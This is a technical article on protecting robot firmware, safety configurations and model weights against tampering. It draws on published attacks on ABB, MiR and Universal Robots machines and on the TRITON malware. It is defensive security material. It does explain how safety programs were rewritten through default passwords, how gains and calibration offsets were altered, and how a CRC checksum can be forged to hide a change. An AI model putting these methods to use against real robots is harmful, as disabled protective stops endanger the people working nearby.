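# Protecting robot firmware, configuration files and AI models against tampering

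## What can be altered in a robot, and how alteration is detected

Software controls how a robot moves. Robot arms weld, grind and lift in factories, and mobile robots carry loads through warehouses, often with people a metre or two away. Before a robot starts work, its manufacturer and the company that installs it assess whether it can hurt anyone. Their assessment applies to the software and settings the robot had at the time. If a failed update or an intruder later changes these, the robot may behave in ways that nobody assessed.

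A robot's firmware, configuration and weights can all be altered. Firmware is the low-level software on the robot's computers, from the first start-up code to the programs in the motor controllers. Configuration is the set of stored values that control how the software behaves, such as speed limits, calibration, and the protective fields in which a person's presence stops the robot. Weights are the learned numbers that determine what a neural network computes. In EU machinery law, corruption means any alteration, intended or not, of hardware, software or data on which safety depends. Tampering covers only deliberate, unauthorized alteration of the data.

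### The computers inside

A robot arm contains several computers. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) gives a detailed public description of the control cabinet of an ABB arm that lifts 6 kg. Its main computer interprets the program and plans the path. An axis computer turns the path into commands for the drive unit, which powers the motors, and reads the joint positions back. The operator holds a teach pendant, a rugged tablet with a joystick and an emergency stop button. A separate safety board, built mostly from relays and fixed circuits, blocks the robot in dangerous conditions. An optional service box links the cabinet to ABB over the mobile phone network. The same researchers compared product lines from ABB, COMAU, Yaskawa, FANUC and KUKA and found that they share a common architecture.

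In that cabinet, nearly everything worth altering was on the main computer's disk. The disk held the firmware images that the axis computer and the pendant loaded at every start-up. It also held the file of parameters that tune the motion of each joint. Calibration values instead came from the sensing electronics. The controller received them at start-up and then worked from its own copy.

The safety board of 2017 gave an intruder little to alter, because the user could not reprogram it. Newer arms have a safety controller, a purpose-built computer with its own settings. ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), the manual for the company's current safety controller, is about 240 pages long, and much of it covers the zones, speed limits and tool shapes that the installer enters. These settings let people work close to the arm without a cage, but they also mean that the limits that determine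 when the arm must stop are now stored in a file. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, a 2025 work that includes a teardown of a small Universal Robots arm, the UR3, describes a similar design, in which a microcontroller separate from the main computer handles the safety logic.

Mobile robots divide the work in much the same way. The Danish manufacturer Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR, 2020) describes its MiR250 as having a navigation and control system that picks the path, a safety system that stops the robot, and a motor and brake system that both of them use. The company's user guide (MiR, 2023) lists the internal parts, including a robot computer, a motor controller board and a safety PLC (programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer used in factory automation). Laser scanners detect people near the robot, and each scanner has its own stored configuration. On ABB's mobile robots,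 the scanners switch between protective fields according to speed and load, so an incorrect field table could give a fast, heavily loaded robot the protective field meant for a slow, empty one.

A server outside the robot assigns jobs, collects logs and often distributes updates. Quarta and colleagues mention a car plant where all 259 robots connect to central control and monitoring systems. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, describe humanoid robots that depend on Linux, shared robot software and over-the-air updates, and that carry AI accelerators such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin. A neural network's weights are usually stored as large, ordinary files on the disk of whichever computer runs the network, with a master copy on a server. At start-up the robot copies them into working memory.

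### Who may change what

Firmware comes from the manufacturer, and factories are reluctant to update it because an update can cause downtime or introduce new bugs. Motor drives may have their own safety firmware. *SAFE.VERIFYFW*, a reference page from the drive maker Kollmorgen, describes an update that requires a user name, a password and a checksum, after which the sender has 30 seconds to deliver the file. The password limits who may send the file and the checksum shows whether it arrived intact, but neither proves who wrote it.

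The integrator, the company that builds the robot into a workplace, is responsible for its safety settings. ABB describes configuring them as a job "normally done initially and then never changed" until the robot's purpose changes. In ABB's system, anyone may draw up a configuration, but loading it requires a specific permission, and locking the finished version requires a second one. Universal Robots requires only a single safety password to unlock the settings, and the page that explains this, *Unlock Safety Settings*, also gives the default password.

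In practice, robots are protected less strictly than the manuals prescribe. Quarta and colleagues surveyed 50 specialists, of whom 20 replied. About 60% of the respondents had needed to customise the default safety measures, and 28% enforced no access control on the controller. The sample is tiny and nearly a decade old, so the percentages are weak evidence, but they suggest that legitimate changes to safety settings are common enough for an illegitimate one to go unnoticed.

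Weights have no comparable routine. Whoever trains the model releases new ones when it improves, which could be every few weeks or never.

### Functional safety, and the opponent it leaves out

Engineers developed functional safety, the discipline for dealing with dangerous machine failures, long before they worried about intruders. Its basic text for machine controls is the international standard ISO 13849-1. A safety function is one whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury, such as stopping the machine when someone steps into a zone. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers' association, the designer must specify what triggers each safety function, what the machine must then do, how quickly, and in which operating modes.

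Each safety function also needs a performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest), which limits how often the function may fail dangerously. In the bands reproduced by IDEC, a maker of industrial components, level d covers rates of at least one but fewer than ten dangerous failures per ten million hours. ABB's safety controller meets level d.

The calculations use a constant failure rate, as ISO notes in its summary of a companion report on them. At a rate of λ per hour, the chance of at least one dangerous failure in t hours is 1 − e^(−λt). For a robot running continuously for 20 years, or 175,200 hours, level d therefore means a chance of between 1.7% and 16% of at least one such failure.

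ABB's main computer sends each ordered motor position to the drive and the safety controller at the same time. The drive then reports the motor's actual position. If the ordered and actual positions differ by more than a permitted lag, the safety controller stops the robot. The safety controller also uses two processors in parallel to check position and speed against the configured limits, and it orders a stop within 4 milliseconds of a violation.

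Design mistakes do not occur at a constant rate, so the standard handles them through a written safety plan, reviews, and tests of the finished function. DGUV notes that the standard does not cover IT security and that its software chapter contains no specific requirements for AI.

Cross-checking between processors and failure-rate calculations do not account for deliberate tampering. If someone raises a speed limit in the safety controller's settings, both processors read the new limit, agree with each other and can enforce it for years. No component has failed, so the calculated failure rate does not change. Attacks also don't arrive at a steady rate. The chance of one may be close to zero until someone finds a flaw, and then high for every robot of that model in the same week. An attacker can also exploit the route that data takes. ABB's drive sends its position reports to the safety controller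 through the main computer, which is harmless when the concern is a failing motor, but protecting the reports from an intruder on the main computer requires a code that the computer cannot forge.

### Four ways to check a file

Take an invented settings file with one line, `speed_limit=250`, in millimetres per second. (The figure is realistic: ABB caps manual-mode speed at 250 mm/s.)

A checksum is a short value computed from data to catch accidental errors. The simplest kind adds up the numbers that represent each character. For a configuration line that sets a limit of 250, the sum is 1379. If one bit flips and turns the 2 into a 6, the limit becomes 650 and the sum becomes 1383, so the controller rejects the file. If the first two digits change places, the limit becomes 520 but the sum is still 1379. Better checksums catch swapped digits too. MiR's *Safety configuration file* lists 32-bit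 checksums, which have about 4.3 billion possible values, for the MiR250's safety PLC and laser scanners. But no checksum stops a forger, who can use the same public method to compute a new checksum for the altered file. A forger can also adjust the file until the old checksum fits, as happened with a safety program on another MiR robot, the MiR100.

A digest is the output of a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. Nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same digest, so comparing a file's digest with that of the original reveals a change such as an edit to `speed_limit=650`, provided that the attacker cannot alter the original's recorded digest. A digest stored beside the file gives almost no protection against tampering, because the attacker can replace both.

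Where the reference is stored matters just as much for checksums. ABB has the safety technician sign a report containing the configuration's checksum and compare that checksum with the one on the pendant. Someone who breaks in over the network cannot edit the paper copy. MiR has users read the current checksums with a configuration program and compare them with the published list. During this check, the program offers to upload data to the safety PLC. MiR tells users to answer "No", but a user who makes a mistake at this step could change the data on the PLC.

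The sender computes a message authentication code from the file and a secret key, and the receiver, who holds the same key, repeats the calculation to check the code. A forger without the key cannot produce the right code for an altered file. However, every robot that can check a code can also make one. If a manufacturer uses one key for a whole product line, a person who extracts it from a single second-hand robot can forge files for all of them.

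A digital signature uses two keys. The manufacturer signs with a private key that never leaves its premises, and the robot checks the signature with a public key that cannot be used to sign.

| What happens to the file | Checksum | Digest | Authentication code | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bit flips by accident | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| A forger alters the file and recomputes the value stored beside it | missed | missed | caught | caught |
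| The forger has also copied every key on the robot | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| Someone puts back last year's file with its matching value | missed | missed | missed | missed |

Signature checks protect a robot only if it performs them with the right key. An intruder who can replace the checking software or the public key doesn't need to forge a signature. A range check can still help when cryptography has failed. For example, ABB's configuration software allows a manual-mode speed limit below 250 mm/s but not above it, no matter who enters the value.

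### Unchanged, genuine, current, secret

Integrity means that the data have not changed, and authenticity means that they come from the expected source. If someone writes a malicious file and publishes its correct digest, the file has integrity but not authenticity.

The last row of the table concerns freshness, meaning that the data are the version that should be in force now. An old file with a valid signature is genuine and unaltered, but it may contain a flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed. Reinstalling such a file is called rollback. Freshness can also be lost by accident. When a user restores ABB's safety settings from a backup, ABB requires no new validation because the configuration is identical to one already validated. But if the integrator enlarged a protective zone after the backup was made, restoring the backup brings back the smaller zone. The restored configuration's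 checksum will match the old signed report, so the technician has to check it against the latest report.

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a file, but it does not necessarily stop them from altering it. Many ciphers combine each bit of the file with a bit of a secret stream, flipping the file's bit wherever the stream has a 1. Suppose a file sets a robot's speed limit to 250. A computer stores the character 2 as 00110010, which the stream 10101100 encrypts to 10011110. A forger who knows where that digit sits in the file, but knows neither the stream nor the key, can flip the third bit from the right to get 10011010. The robot decrypts this without an error to 00110110, which is the character 6, and the limit becomes 650.

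Modern encryption schemes attach an authentication code for this reason. The ABB arm in Quarta and colleagues' 2017 study relied on encryption to protect the integrity of some safety-critical configuration files. The researchers could alter these files because the controller's firmware contained everything they needed to reconstruct the keys.

### When the alteration happens

A check detects only alterations made after someone computes the reference value and before the robot compares the data with it. Data can also be altered before or after that period.

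Checks against a reference value cannot detect changes made before release, because the value does not exist yet. If a developer's computer is compromised, or the training data of a robot policy (a neural network that turns camera images into movements) contain planted examples, the manufacturer signs the bad version and every later check accepts it. Mistakes can also enter at this stage. *Impact of security on safety*, Karachristou and Clark's guidance on collaborative robots, lists accidental misconfiguration by a user among the tampering threats. The remedy is to test how the robot behaves. ABB, for example, has the installer drive the arm across the border of each protective zone, at two or more points on every side, and confirm that the supervision triggers.

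Data in transit move over the internet, on a USB stick or along a cable inside the cabinet. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, covers both hostile updates and harmless-looking failures such as damaged update packages and model versions that do not fit the software. Encrypted connections help, and ABB tells programmers in its *Security guidelines* to verify the certificate that a current controller uses to prove its identity. However, an encrypted connection protects data only until they arrive. Inside the 2017 cabinet, the pendant fetched its firmware at every start-up and ran it without checking a signature.

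Data spend most of their time in storage, where an intruder has months to tamper with them. A signature check at installation cannot detect changes made later. Verified start-up repeats the check each time the robot switches on, with each piece of software checking the next. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a scheme for signing model weights that lets a robot's computer check the files before loading them.

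Even after data have passed every check and been loaded into memory, a faulty chip or an attacker who can disturb the memory hardware may flip bits in the working copy, while the file on disk keeps its valid signature. An older method of detecting such errors is to run the same calculation on two processors in parallel, since their results will differ if a bit flips in only one of them. A neural network normally runs on a single accelerator, so there is no second result to compare.

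The known cases and protection schemes cover these combinations unevenly:

| | Before release | In transit | In storage | In memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | – | ABB arm: unsigned pendant firmware; Unitree robots: signed updates | Unitree robots: verified start-up | – |
| Configuration | Accidental misconfiguration of a collaborative robot | – | ABB arm: motion parameters; MiR100: safety program | – |
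| Weights | Robot policies corrupted before signing | OpenSSF model signing | OpenSSF model signing | Bit flips in a model's weights |

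## Motion parameters altered on an ABB industrial robot

By 2017 security researchers had reported many flaws in factory equipment, but hardly anyone had tested what an intruder could make a robot arm physically do. Quarta and colleagues, from the Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro, tested this on the ABB arm described above, a caged six-joint IRB 140 with an IRC5 controller. The whole installation cost about $75,000.

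They sorted the possible attacks into five classes. An intruder can change the parameters of the control loops that drive the joints, the calibration of the joint sensors, or the program that the robot runs. An intruder can also falsify what the pendant displays, or change the robot's real state, for instance from manual to automatic mode, without the operator knowing.

### What the team changed

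The team first took over the main computer over the network, without a valid password. The controller did not enforce passwords during startup, one built-in account had a fixed password, and some services accepted messages too long for their memory buffers. Few obstacles remained after that, because the other computers in the cabinet accepted whatever the main computer sent them.

The researchers measured only one effect on movement. They halved the first joint's proportional gain, which sets how strongly the motor corrects a position error, and had the arm follow a straight horizontal line. The tool strayed by less than 2 mm. *Rogue Robots*, a companion report by Maggi, Quarta and colleagues, describes the same test with a stylus in the robot's grip and a tablet under it. The normal and altered lines looked the same, and an operator standing beside the arm would not have noticed a difference.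 The robot ran its original program throughout. A 2 mm error can still ruin a machined part or weaken a weld in a car body.

The evidence on calibration is weaker. The team loaded files with false calibration values onto the controller but never started the robot, because the attack was meant to force the joints past their mechanical limits and they could not risk breaking the arm. A technician who normally operated the robot looked at the values and confirmed that they would be destructive. The team also read the code that supervises speed and position and found only checks that an intruder on the main computer could bypass. Their conclusion is probably right, but it rests on informed opinion rather than measurements.

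For the display attack, Maggi and colleagues altered the pendant's unsigned firmware so that the screen showed manual mode with the motors off while the robot was in automatic mode with the motors on. ABB disputed that this endangers people. In a reply that the researchers added in May 2017, the company pointed out that the display is not part of the safety system, and that anyone who enters the guarded area in automatic mode triggers a protective stop whatever the screen shows. The researchers answered that their survey had found workplaces that do not follow the rules on guarding, and that their own test setup did not comply either. Both points are valid, since a false display should not injure anyone in a properly guarded cell but does remove a warning that people rely on in a badly guarded one.

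### What ABB fixed and what later tests found

ABB (2016) had published fixes the previous November. Its advisory lists five flaws and gives corrected versions for three lines of controller software. ABB could not fully remove the authentication bypass from the older 5.x line. The bypass remained on the service port, where technicians plug in a laptop. The company knew of no real attacks using these flaws.

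All five are ways to get into the controller or run code on it. The advisory does not mention the weakly encrypted parameter files or the unsigned pendant firmware, although Quarta and colleagues write that ABB patched or mitigated everything in their paper. If the parameter files are still weakly encrypted and the firmware is still unsigned, an attacker who finds another way in could alter them just as easily.

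Pogliani, Quarta and colleagues (2019) found another way into the controller when they re-examined ABB's permission system in *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory*. They created a user who was allowed only to edit and run robot programs, not to access files. That user could still read or change any file on the controller, including the list of permissions, because the programs ran with full privileges.

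In 2020 the security firm Alias Robotics reported about 25 flaws in a compact version of the IRC5 with the same model of arm. The count means little, because the firm sells security tests and acknowledges that ABB pointed out patches the firm had missed. Mayoral-Vilches, Abad-Fernández and colleagues (2020) write in *alurity, a toolbox for robot cybersecurity* that the testers used a real arm and pendant but sometimes emulated the controller from pieces of its firmware. The firm's more important findings were that several robots in production still used default passwords printed in public manuals, and that one of ABB's suppliers had no plans to patch its parts because it no longer supported them.

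A similar flaw has been found in newer software. GCVE (2024), a public vulnerability database, records that a specially crafted message could stop the robot or run arbitrary code on both the IRC5 and its successor, the OmniCore. *CVE-2024-1913* (2024), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, classes the flaw as an out-of-bounds write, the same kind of memory error that the Milan team exploited. Even after eight years of patches, it would be unwise to protect motion parameters on the assumption that nobody will get into the main computer.

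### Normal commands, wrong movement

A robot program specifies where the arm should go but leaves out many of the values that determine how it gets there, which Pogliani and colleagues call implicit parameters. For example, the controller needs the arm's weight to calculate the force for a movement. If the stored weight is wrong, the arm misses its target even when the program is correct.

The effect of a gain is easy to calculate in a simplified case. A controller of the kind in the IRC5 computes the motor command from the position error e, the difference between the wanted and the measured angle:

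command = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Kp is the proportional gain. Suppose only the proportional term acts and the command sets the joint's speed. To follow a target that turns at a steady speed ω, the joint must also turn at ω, so Kp·e = ω and the joint trails its target by e = ω/Kp. With an invented gain of 20 per second and a target turning at 5 degrees per second, the lag is 0.25°. Halving the gain doubles the lag to 0.5°, which puts a point 450 mm from the axis about 2 mm further behind. The other two terms change these figures on a real robot. The tool's line bends when one joint trails more than the others, whereas slowing every joint by the same proportion would only make the tool follow the right line slightly late.

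Raising a gain can do more harm by making the joint unstable. At each small time step, the controller corrects the joint's error e by a multiple g of that error, leaving (1 − g)·e. If g is 1.9, the joint overshoots each time but the error shrinks by a tenth per step, so an error of 1° falls to 0.12° after 20 steps. If g is 2.1, the error grows by a tenth per step and reaches 6.7°. A competent engineer would keep g well below 2, but an intruder could raise it above that. Quarta and colleagues warn that this kind of instability can cause overshoot and mechanical damage, but they were not allowed to test it.

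Calibration errors are harder to detect because they corrupt the measurement itself. The controller adds a stored offset to each raw sensor reading to get the joint's angle. If the offset is wrong by 2°, the controller still moves the joint until the calculated angle matches the target, so it calculates no error even though the joint is 2° off. On an arm with a reach of 800 mm, this puts the tool up to 28 mm out of position. Any software limit on the joint's travel is also off by 2°, as is any position check that uses the same offset. If someone changes the value while the arm is moving, the calculated angle jumps and working supervision can stop the robot, but a change made while the arm is stationary gives no such signal.

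### Protecting the parameters

The obvious fix for the 2017 controller is to replace its homemade encryption with signatures. Quarta and colleagues propose that the manufacturer act as a certificate authority and issue each customer a certificate. A customer could then sign files only for its own robots. To keep programming convenient, they would let unsigned programs run in manual mode but require a signature before the robot switches to automatic, perhaps from a smart card plugged into the pendant.

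That exemption is sensible for programs, but a manufacturer should not extend it to motion parameters. The IRC5's control-loop parameters include the speed limit for manual mode, when somebody stands next to the arm.

Customers need to change some parameters, such as the weight of a new gripper. One way to allow this is to split the configuration into two files. The manufacturer signs a base file that contains the gains for that model of arm and lists the fields a customer may override, with the permitted range for each. The customer signs a short local file containing their own values for those fields. For the IRB 140, the base file could permit a payload from 0 to 6 kg, and the customer could sign a value of 4.2 kg. The controller would reject a payload of 9 kg no matter who signed it, and would accept new gains only if ABB had signed them.

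Hard limits compiled into the firmware work even when someone has stolen a signing key. Surve and colleagues ask for such limits at the control level in humanoid robots. Tight limits are difficult to set because one model of ABB controller drives many different arms. A limit that suits all of them will be loose, and a limit for each arm depends on a stored value that identifies the arm. A floor of 80% of the nominal gain would have stopped the 2017 experiment but would still allow a cut to 85%.

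Permissions control who can make edits. ABB told the Milan researchers that its user accounts were meant more to prevent mistakes than to keep intruders out, so they should be judged mainly as a safeguard against mistakes. Some permissions were enforced only by the software on the user's own device, and a default account without a password could not be removed. A permission system meant to stop an attacker has to restrict programs as well as the people who start them. It also needs to record who changed what, which the EU Machinery Regulation requires.

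A runtime comparison can detect a gain that someone changes in memory after the controller has loaded the file, which a signature check would miss. When the installer approves the robot, a tool records the values in use, or a digest of them, as a baseline. While the robot works, a monitor repeatedly reads the values from memory and compares them with the baseline. If it checks every 10 seconds, an altered gain can act for up to 10 seconds before the monitor detects it. That delay is acceptable for protecting a batch of parts, but too long to protect someone's hand. Values that change in normal work, such as the payload after the gripper picks something up, need a permitted range instead of a digest.

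The monitor must also read the values without going through the main computer, because a compromised main computer can return the approved values instead of the actual ones. On the IRC5, a monitor with its own connection to the sensing electronics could have detected a change by comparing the original calibration data with the controller's copy, unless the intruder had altered the original too.

When all of this fails, a safety controller limits the damage, whatever the reason the arm is moving too fast or entering a forbidden zone. But an error of 2 mm will rarely take an arm out of its permitted zone, so the controller protects people far better than it protects products. If it calculates positions from the same calibration file as the main computer, it will also have the 28 mm error described above, so it needs its own copy. Its settings and program need protection too. *An Introduction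 to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that rewrote the safety program of a MiR100 mobile robot.

### Calibration, which nobody can sign in advance

The manufacturer can sign gains at the factory because they are the same for every robot of a given model. Calibration values are specific to each arm, since they depend on how each sensor sits on its joint, and they change when a technician replaces a motor. That may happen at night in a plant with no internet connection, so somebody has to approve the new values on the spot.

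The simplest option is a key held on the robot, preferably in a chip that never releases it. After the calibration routine, the chip computes an authentication code over the new values, and the controller checks the code at every start-up. This needs no card or network. However, the code proves only that some software on this robot requested it, and an intruder on the main computer can request one too. The chip should therefore compute a code only when a person has turned a physical switch. The IRB 140's controller had a suitable one, a key switch wired to the safety board. ABB's YuMi, which works beside people without a cage, appeared from its program code to change modes in software, but the Milan team had no YuMi to test.

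A technician can sign the values with a credential, such as a smart card with a private key, which ties them to a person. The manufacturer or plant owner certifies the card, and the robot checks both the certificate and the signature. Each technician needs their own card, because a shared credential would not identify the signer. Pogliani and colleagues found that the calibration screen on Universal Robots' arms opened with a predefined password that was printed in the service manual and identical on every robot. As the 2017 display attack makes clear, an altered pendant can show the technician one set of values and send another to the card for signing, so the technician needs to read the values on a separate device before approving them.

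A plausibility range needs no keys. The controller rejects any offset outside what the manufacturer has seen on healthy arms. If healthy offsets vary by up to 1° either way and the limit is 1.5°, an intruder can still change a true offset of zero to 1.5°, which shifts the arm by about 21 mm at a reach of 800 mm.

| What happens | Key held on the robot | Technician's credential | Plausibility range |
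|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies in the file from another arm | caught, if each robot has its own key | caught, if the signature covers the serial number | missed if the values are in range |
| An intruder on the main computer writes a new offset | missed if the chip signs on request | caught | missed if in range |
| A technician measures badly and gets an absurd value | missed | missed | caught |
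| A technician deliberately enters a slightly false value | missed | missed, but the signature names the card | missed |
| A backup restores the values from before a repair | missed without a counter | missed without a counter | missed if in range |

The case in the last row is likely to be the most common in practice, and it can happen without an attacker. The robot can reject the old file by using a counter that increases with each calibration and is stored where restoring a backup cannot reset it.

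The three methods have different weaknesses, so using them together makes sense. But all of them fail if an intruder controls the computer that runs the check. Moving the check from the main computer to the axis computer would not have helped in 2017, because the axis computer loaded its own firmware, unsigned, from the main computer.

A plant can also test the robot without cryptography. After each calibration, and at intervals afterwards, the robot moves its tool to a fixed pin in the cell, and a separate sensor or a person with a gauge measures the gap. An offset that is wrong by 2° produces a gap of many millimetres, even if the offset was validly signed. The test can miss errors smaller than the gauge's tolerance, and a single position may not reveal an error in every joint. Each test also interrupts production, so the plant has to decide how many bad parts it is willing to make between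 tests.

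## A safety program rewritten on a MiR100 mobile robot

The MiR100 is a wheeled robot that carries goods around factories. Its laser scanners send signals to a safety PLC, which cuts the power to the motors when something is too close. Unlike the safety board in ABB's 2017 cabinet, this PLC runs a program that an intruder could rewrite. *Case study* (2019) describes how Taurer, Breiling and colleagues at the Austrian research institute Joanneum replaced that program remotely.

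Zhu and colleagues explain that two default passwords were enough to rewrite the robot's safety program. The robot ran its own Wi-Fi hotspot with a default password, and nothing separated the hotspot from the robot's internal network, so anyone who joined the hotspot could reach the safety PLC. The PLC also still had its default password, which let the team read the safety program, change it slightly to ignore the scanners, and load it back.

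Afterwards, the robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. The scanners also send data to the navigation software, which the team had not changed, so the robot would have driven as usual in an empty corridor. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry for this flaw, *CVE-2020-10276*, this makes the change hard to detect before an incident. The people most at risk would be those who step out too late for the robot to plan a way round them, which is when the safety PLC is needed.

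A bystander might not have been able to stop the robot either. Zhu and colleagues write that the change could disable the emergency stop, and the manufacturer, Mobile Industrial Robots, agrees in *PSA-007* (2021). An emergency stop button wired directly into the motors' power supply would keep working whatever the PLC's program did.

### Fixes for new robots and old ones

The default PLC password is listed as CVE-2020-10276 and the default Wi-Fi password as CVE-2020-10269. MiR rates the severity of both at 9.8 out of 10. In *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA rates the PLC flaw at 8.8, assuming that the attacker must first get onto the robot's own network, which the default Wi-Fi password made easy.

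The published lists of affected robots differ. MITRE's *CVE-2020-10276*, the original record, covers only the MiR100 with software up to version 2.8.1.1. CISA names five models with software older than version 2.10.2.1 and passes on MiR's advice to update. MiR's own advisory covers all its robots and software versions.

Owners should go by MiR's list, because fixing this flaw requires a new password rather than an update. Since June 2020, MiR has shipped every robot with unique passwords for the PLC and the hotspot, printed on paper. Owners of older robots have to change both by hand. Mobile Industrial Robots' *PSA-002* (2021) also tells them to switch the hotspot off after the initial setup. Zhu and colleagues describe the flaw as fixed, which is true of new robots, but an older robot is still as exposed as it was in 2019 if its owner never changed the passwords.

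### Robot arms, and an attack on a real plant

In 2017, the security firm IOActive also altered safety settings on robot arms from Universal Robots. *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* describes how the firm combined six flaws to change the safety limits and disable both the emergency buttons and the safety planes, which are virtual walls that the arm must not cross. IOActive developed the attack on the manufacturer's simulator, using the real control program. An intruder on the main computer could replace the file that held the safety settings, and the robot would load the new settings at its next restart.

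Two years later, in *Industrial robot ransomware*, Mayoral-Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) disabled the default safety configuration of a real UR3 arm while demonstrating malware that locks a robot until the owner pays. They report that company representatives told them the robot "is designed to be open". The evidence about a third manufacturer, Fanuc, is weaker. *Security Analysis of the Robot Simulation Software ROBOGUIDE*, a thesis from Paderborn University, lists 32 flaws in Fanuc's simulator and predicts, but does not show by testing, that 28 of them also affect physical robots.

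All of these were demonstrations. The known case outside research is TRITON, malware that intruders used in 2017 against the Triconex safety controllers of an industrial plant in the Middle East. These controllers are meant to shut down the plant's process in an emergency. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, the intruders moved through the plant's office and control networks to reach the safety system. The US government attributes the malware to TsNIIKhM, a Russian state research institute.

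The intruders used an engineering workstation to reprogram the controllers, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. Some controllers compared the code on their redundant processors, found a mismatch and shut the plant down safely. This comparison would not have detected tampering that left the copies identical. FireEye, the security company that investigated, judged with moderate confidence that the shutdown was an accident and that the attackers were preparing to cause physical damage.

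TRITON was built for one controller model running specific firmware, so it poses no direct threat to a robot. But robots of the same model differ from one another far less than process plants do, so an attacker could probably reuse a comparable attack more easily on robots.

### Passwords, switches, checksums and restarts

Passwords are the most common protection for safety settings. Universal Robots' *PolyScope X Software Handbook* (2026), the manual for the company's current software, describes separate passwords for safety settings, system administration and changes of operating mode. The administrator has to replace the default administration password before it will unlock anything. No such rule applies to the safety password, and Universal Robots' *Preparing the Robot Safety Settings* has users unlock the speed limit with the default. ABB's *Programming of AC500-S safety CPU*, the manual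 for one of its safety PLCs, is stricter and requires the administrator to set a password for each new safety project.

A password on a settings screen does not protect the underlying file. In *Security Analysis of Software Updates for Industrial Robots*, Chan, Chow and Tang (2022) found that, in older Universal Robots software, anyone able to write to the robot's disk could replace the stored safety password, or delete it to remove the restriction.

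Triconex controllers have a physical key switch that determines whether they accept a new program, and nobody can turn it over a network. According to CISA's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, TRITON could work only with the key in the programming position. Someone at the plant had left it there. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security therefore recommends displaying an alarm whenever the key is in that position and keeping the key somewhere secure.

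Universal Robots lets integrators add an external selector that switches the robot between manual and automatic mode, in place of the screen or network commands. In automatic mode, users cannot save changes to programs or installations. This helps prevent careless edits on the pendant, but the 2017 attack replaced the settings file without using the pendant. A switch would have stopped the attack only if the safety controller had read the switch directly and rejected new settings while it was off.

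Checksums are meant to reveal changes that get past the other safeguards. Universal Robots' arms show a checksum on the screen. The installer copies it onto a label on the control box or into the commissioning record, much as with ABB's signed report. ABB's tool for the AC500-S compares checksums automatically. If the checksum of a safety library (a set of ready-made safety functions) has changed, the tool will not compile the project until an engineer replaces the library by hand.

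Universal Robots writes that its checksum changes "if and only if" the safety configuration changes. No fixed-length checksum can guarantee this, because there are more possible configurations than checksum values. IOActive exploited this by giving the altered file the same checksum as the original, because it expected installers to have noted that number. For an intruder who controls the screen, it is even easier to display the old number whatever the file contains.

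Finally, changing the safety settings can force the robot to stop. In PolyScope X, the user applies new safety settings with a button marked "Apply and restart". The restart prevents the arm from continuing a movement under new limits and shows people nearby that something has changed. But IOActive's attack triggered the restart itself and closed any messages on the screen. The robot would be safer if it stayed stopped until someone pressed a button wired to the safety controller.

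Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues quote a Universal Robots instruction that after any change to a safety parameter "the complete robot system shall be considered new" and must undergo a new risk assessment and approval. People can follow this instruction only if somebody notices the change. PolyScope X logs security-relevant changes but keeps the log for only 90 days, so an inspector who comes once a year could easily miss one.

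### Why a checksum stops accidents but not forgers

A 32-bit checksum has 2³² possible values, so a file that a fault scrambles at random has about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching the original checksum. If every robot in a fleet of 1,000 had its settings file damaged this way once a day, one damaged file would pass the check about every 11,800 years on average.

For a forger the odds are completely different. Many 32-bit checksums are cyclic redundancy checks (CRCs), which are linear. Each bit in the file that is set to 1 makes a fixed contribution to the checksum, whatever the other bits are. The contributions combine digit by digit, and two 1s in the same place cancel to 0. (A real CRC also mixes in some constants, but these do not affect the argument.)

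A toy checksum of three bits shows the consequence. Suppose a file has one bit that switches a protective stop off, followed by three spare bits that the controller ignores:

| Bit | Contribution when it is 1 |
|---|---|
| Protective stop off | 101 |
| Spare bit A | 111 |
| Spare bit B | 110 |
| Spare bit C | 011 |

In the original file, the first bit is 0, A and C are 1, and B is 0. The checksum is 111 combined with 011, which gives 100. Setting the first bit to 1 switches off the protective stop and changes the checksum to 001. To restore it to 100, the forger has to change spare bits whose values combine to 101. B and C have the values 110 and 011, which combine to 101, so the forger sets B to 1 and C to 0.

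The three spare bits have eight possible settings, and each one produces a different checksum, so the forger can obtain any checksum. A 32-bit CRC works the same way with 32 spare bits, or four bytes. The forger can use any four adjacent bytes that can be set freely, such as those in a comment or an unused field. To find the right values, a computer solves 32 simple equations, which takes a fraction of a second.

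Banning comments and unused fields would not help much, because a forger could hide the same adjustment in the last decimal places of real settings. A non-linear checksum of the same length would not help much either, because a computer that tries 100 million variants per second would find a match in about 43 seconds on average.

### What a key changes, and what it costs

An attacker without the key cannot compute a valid authentication code or signature. If the MiR100's PLC had accepted only signed programs, the researchers could have used the two default passwords to read the safety program but not to run an altered one. Safety settings would need the integrator's signature as well as the manufacturer's, as with the signed parameter files proposed for ABB's arm.

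The signing key is safer on a smart card that the engineer removes after use than on the engineering workstation. The TRITON attackers worked from such a workstation, and if it had held a key that signed programs automatically, it would have signed theirs too. A physical switch on the controller still helps if someone leaves the card in.

An authentication code takes less computing than a signature, but the robot must hold the secret key. Chan and colleagues found this danger in the update files for the UR3, which relied on encryption and a digest stored in the same file. Every software version they examined, from 3.5.4 to 3.14.3, contained the same encryption key. With this key they could make false updates that looked genuine, so they recommended signatures instead.

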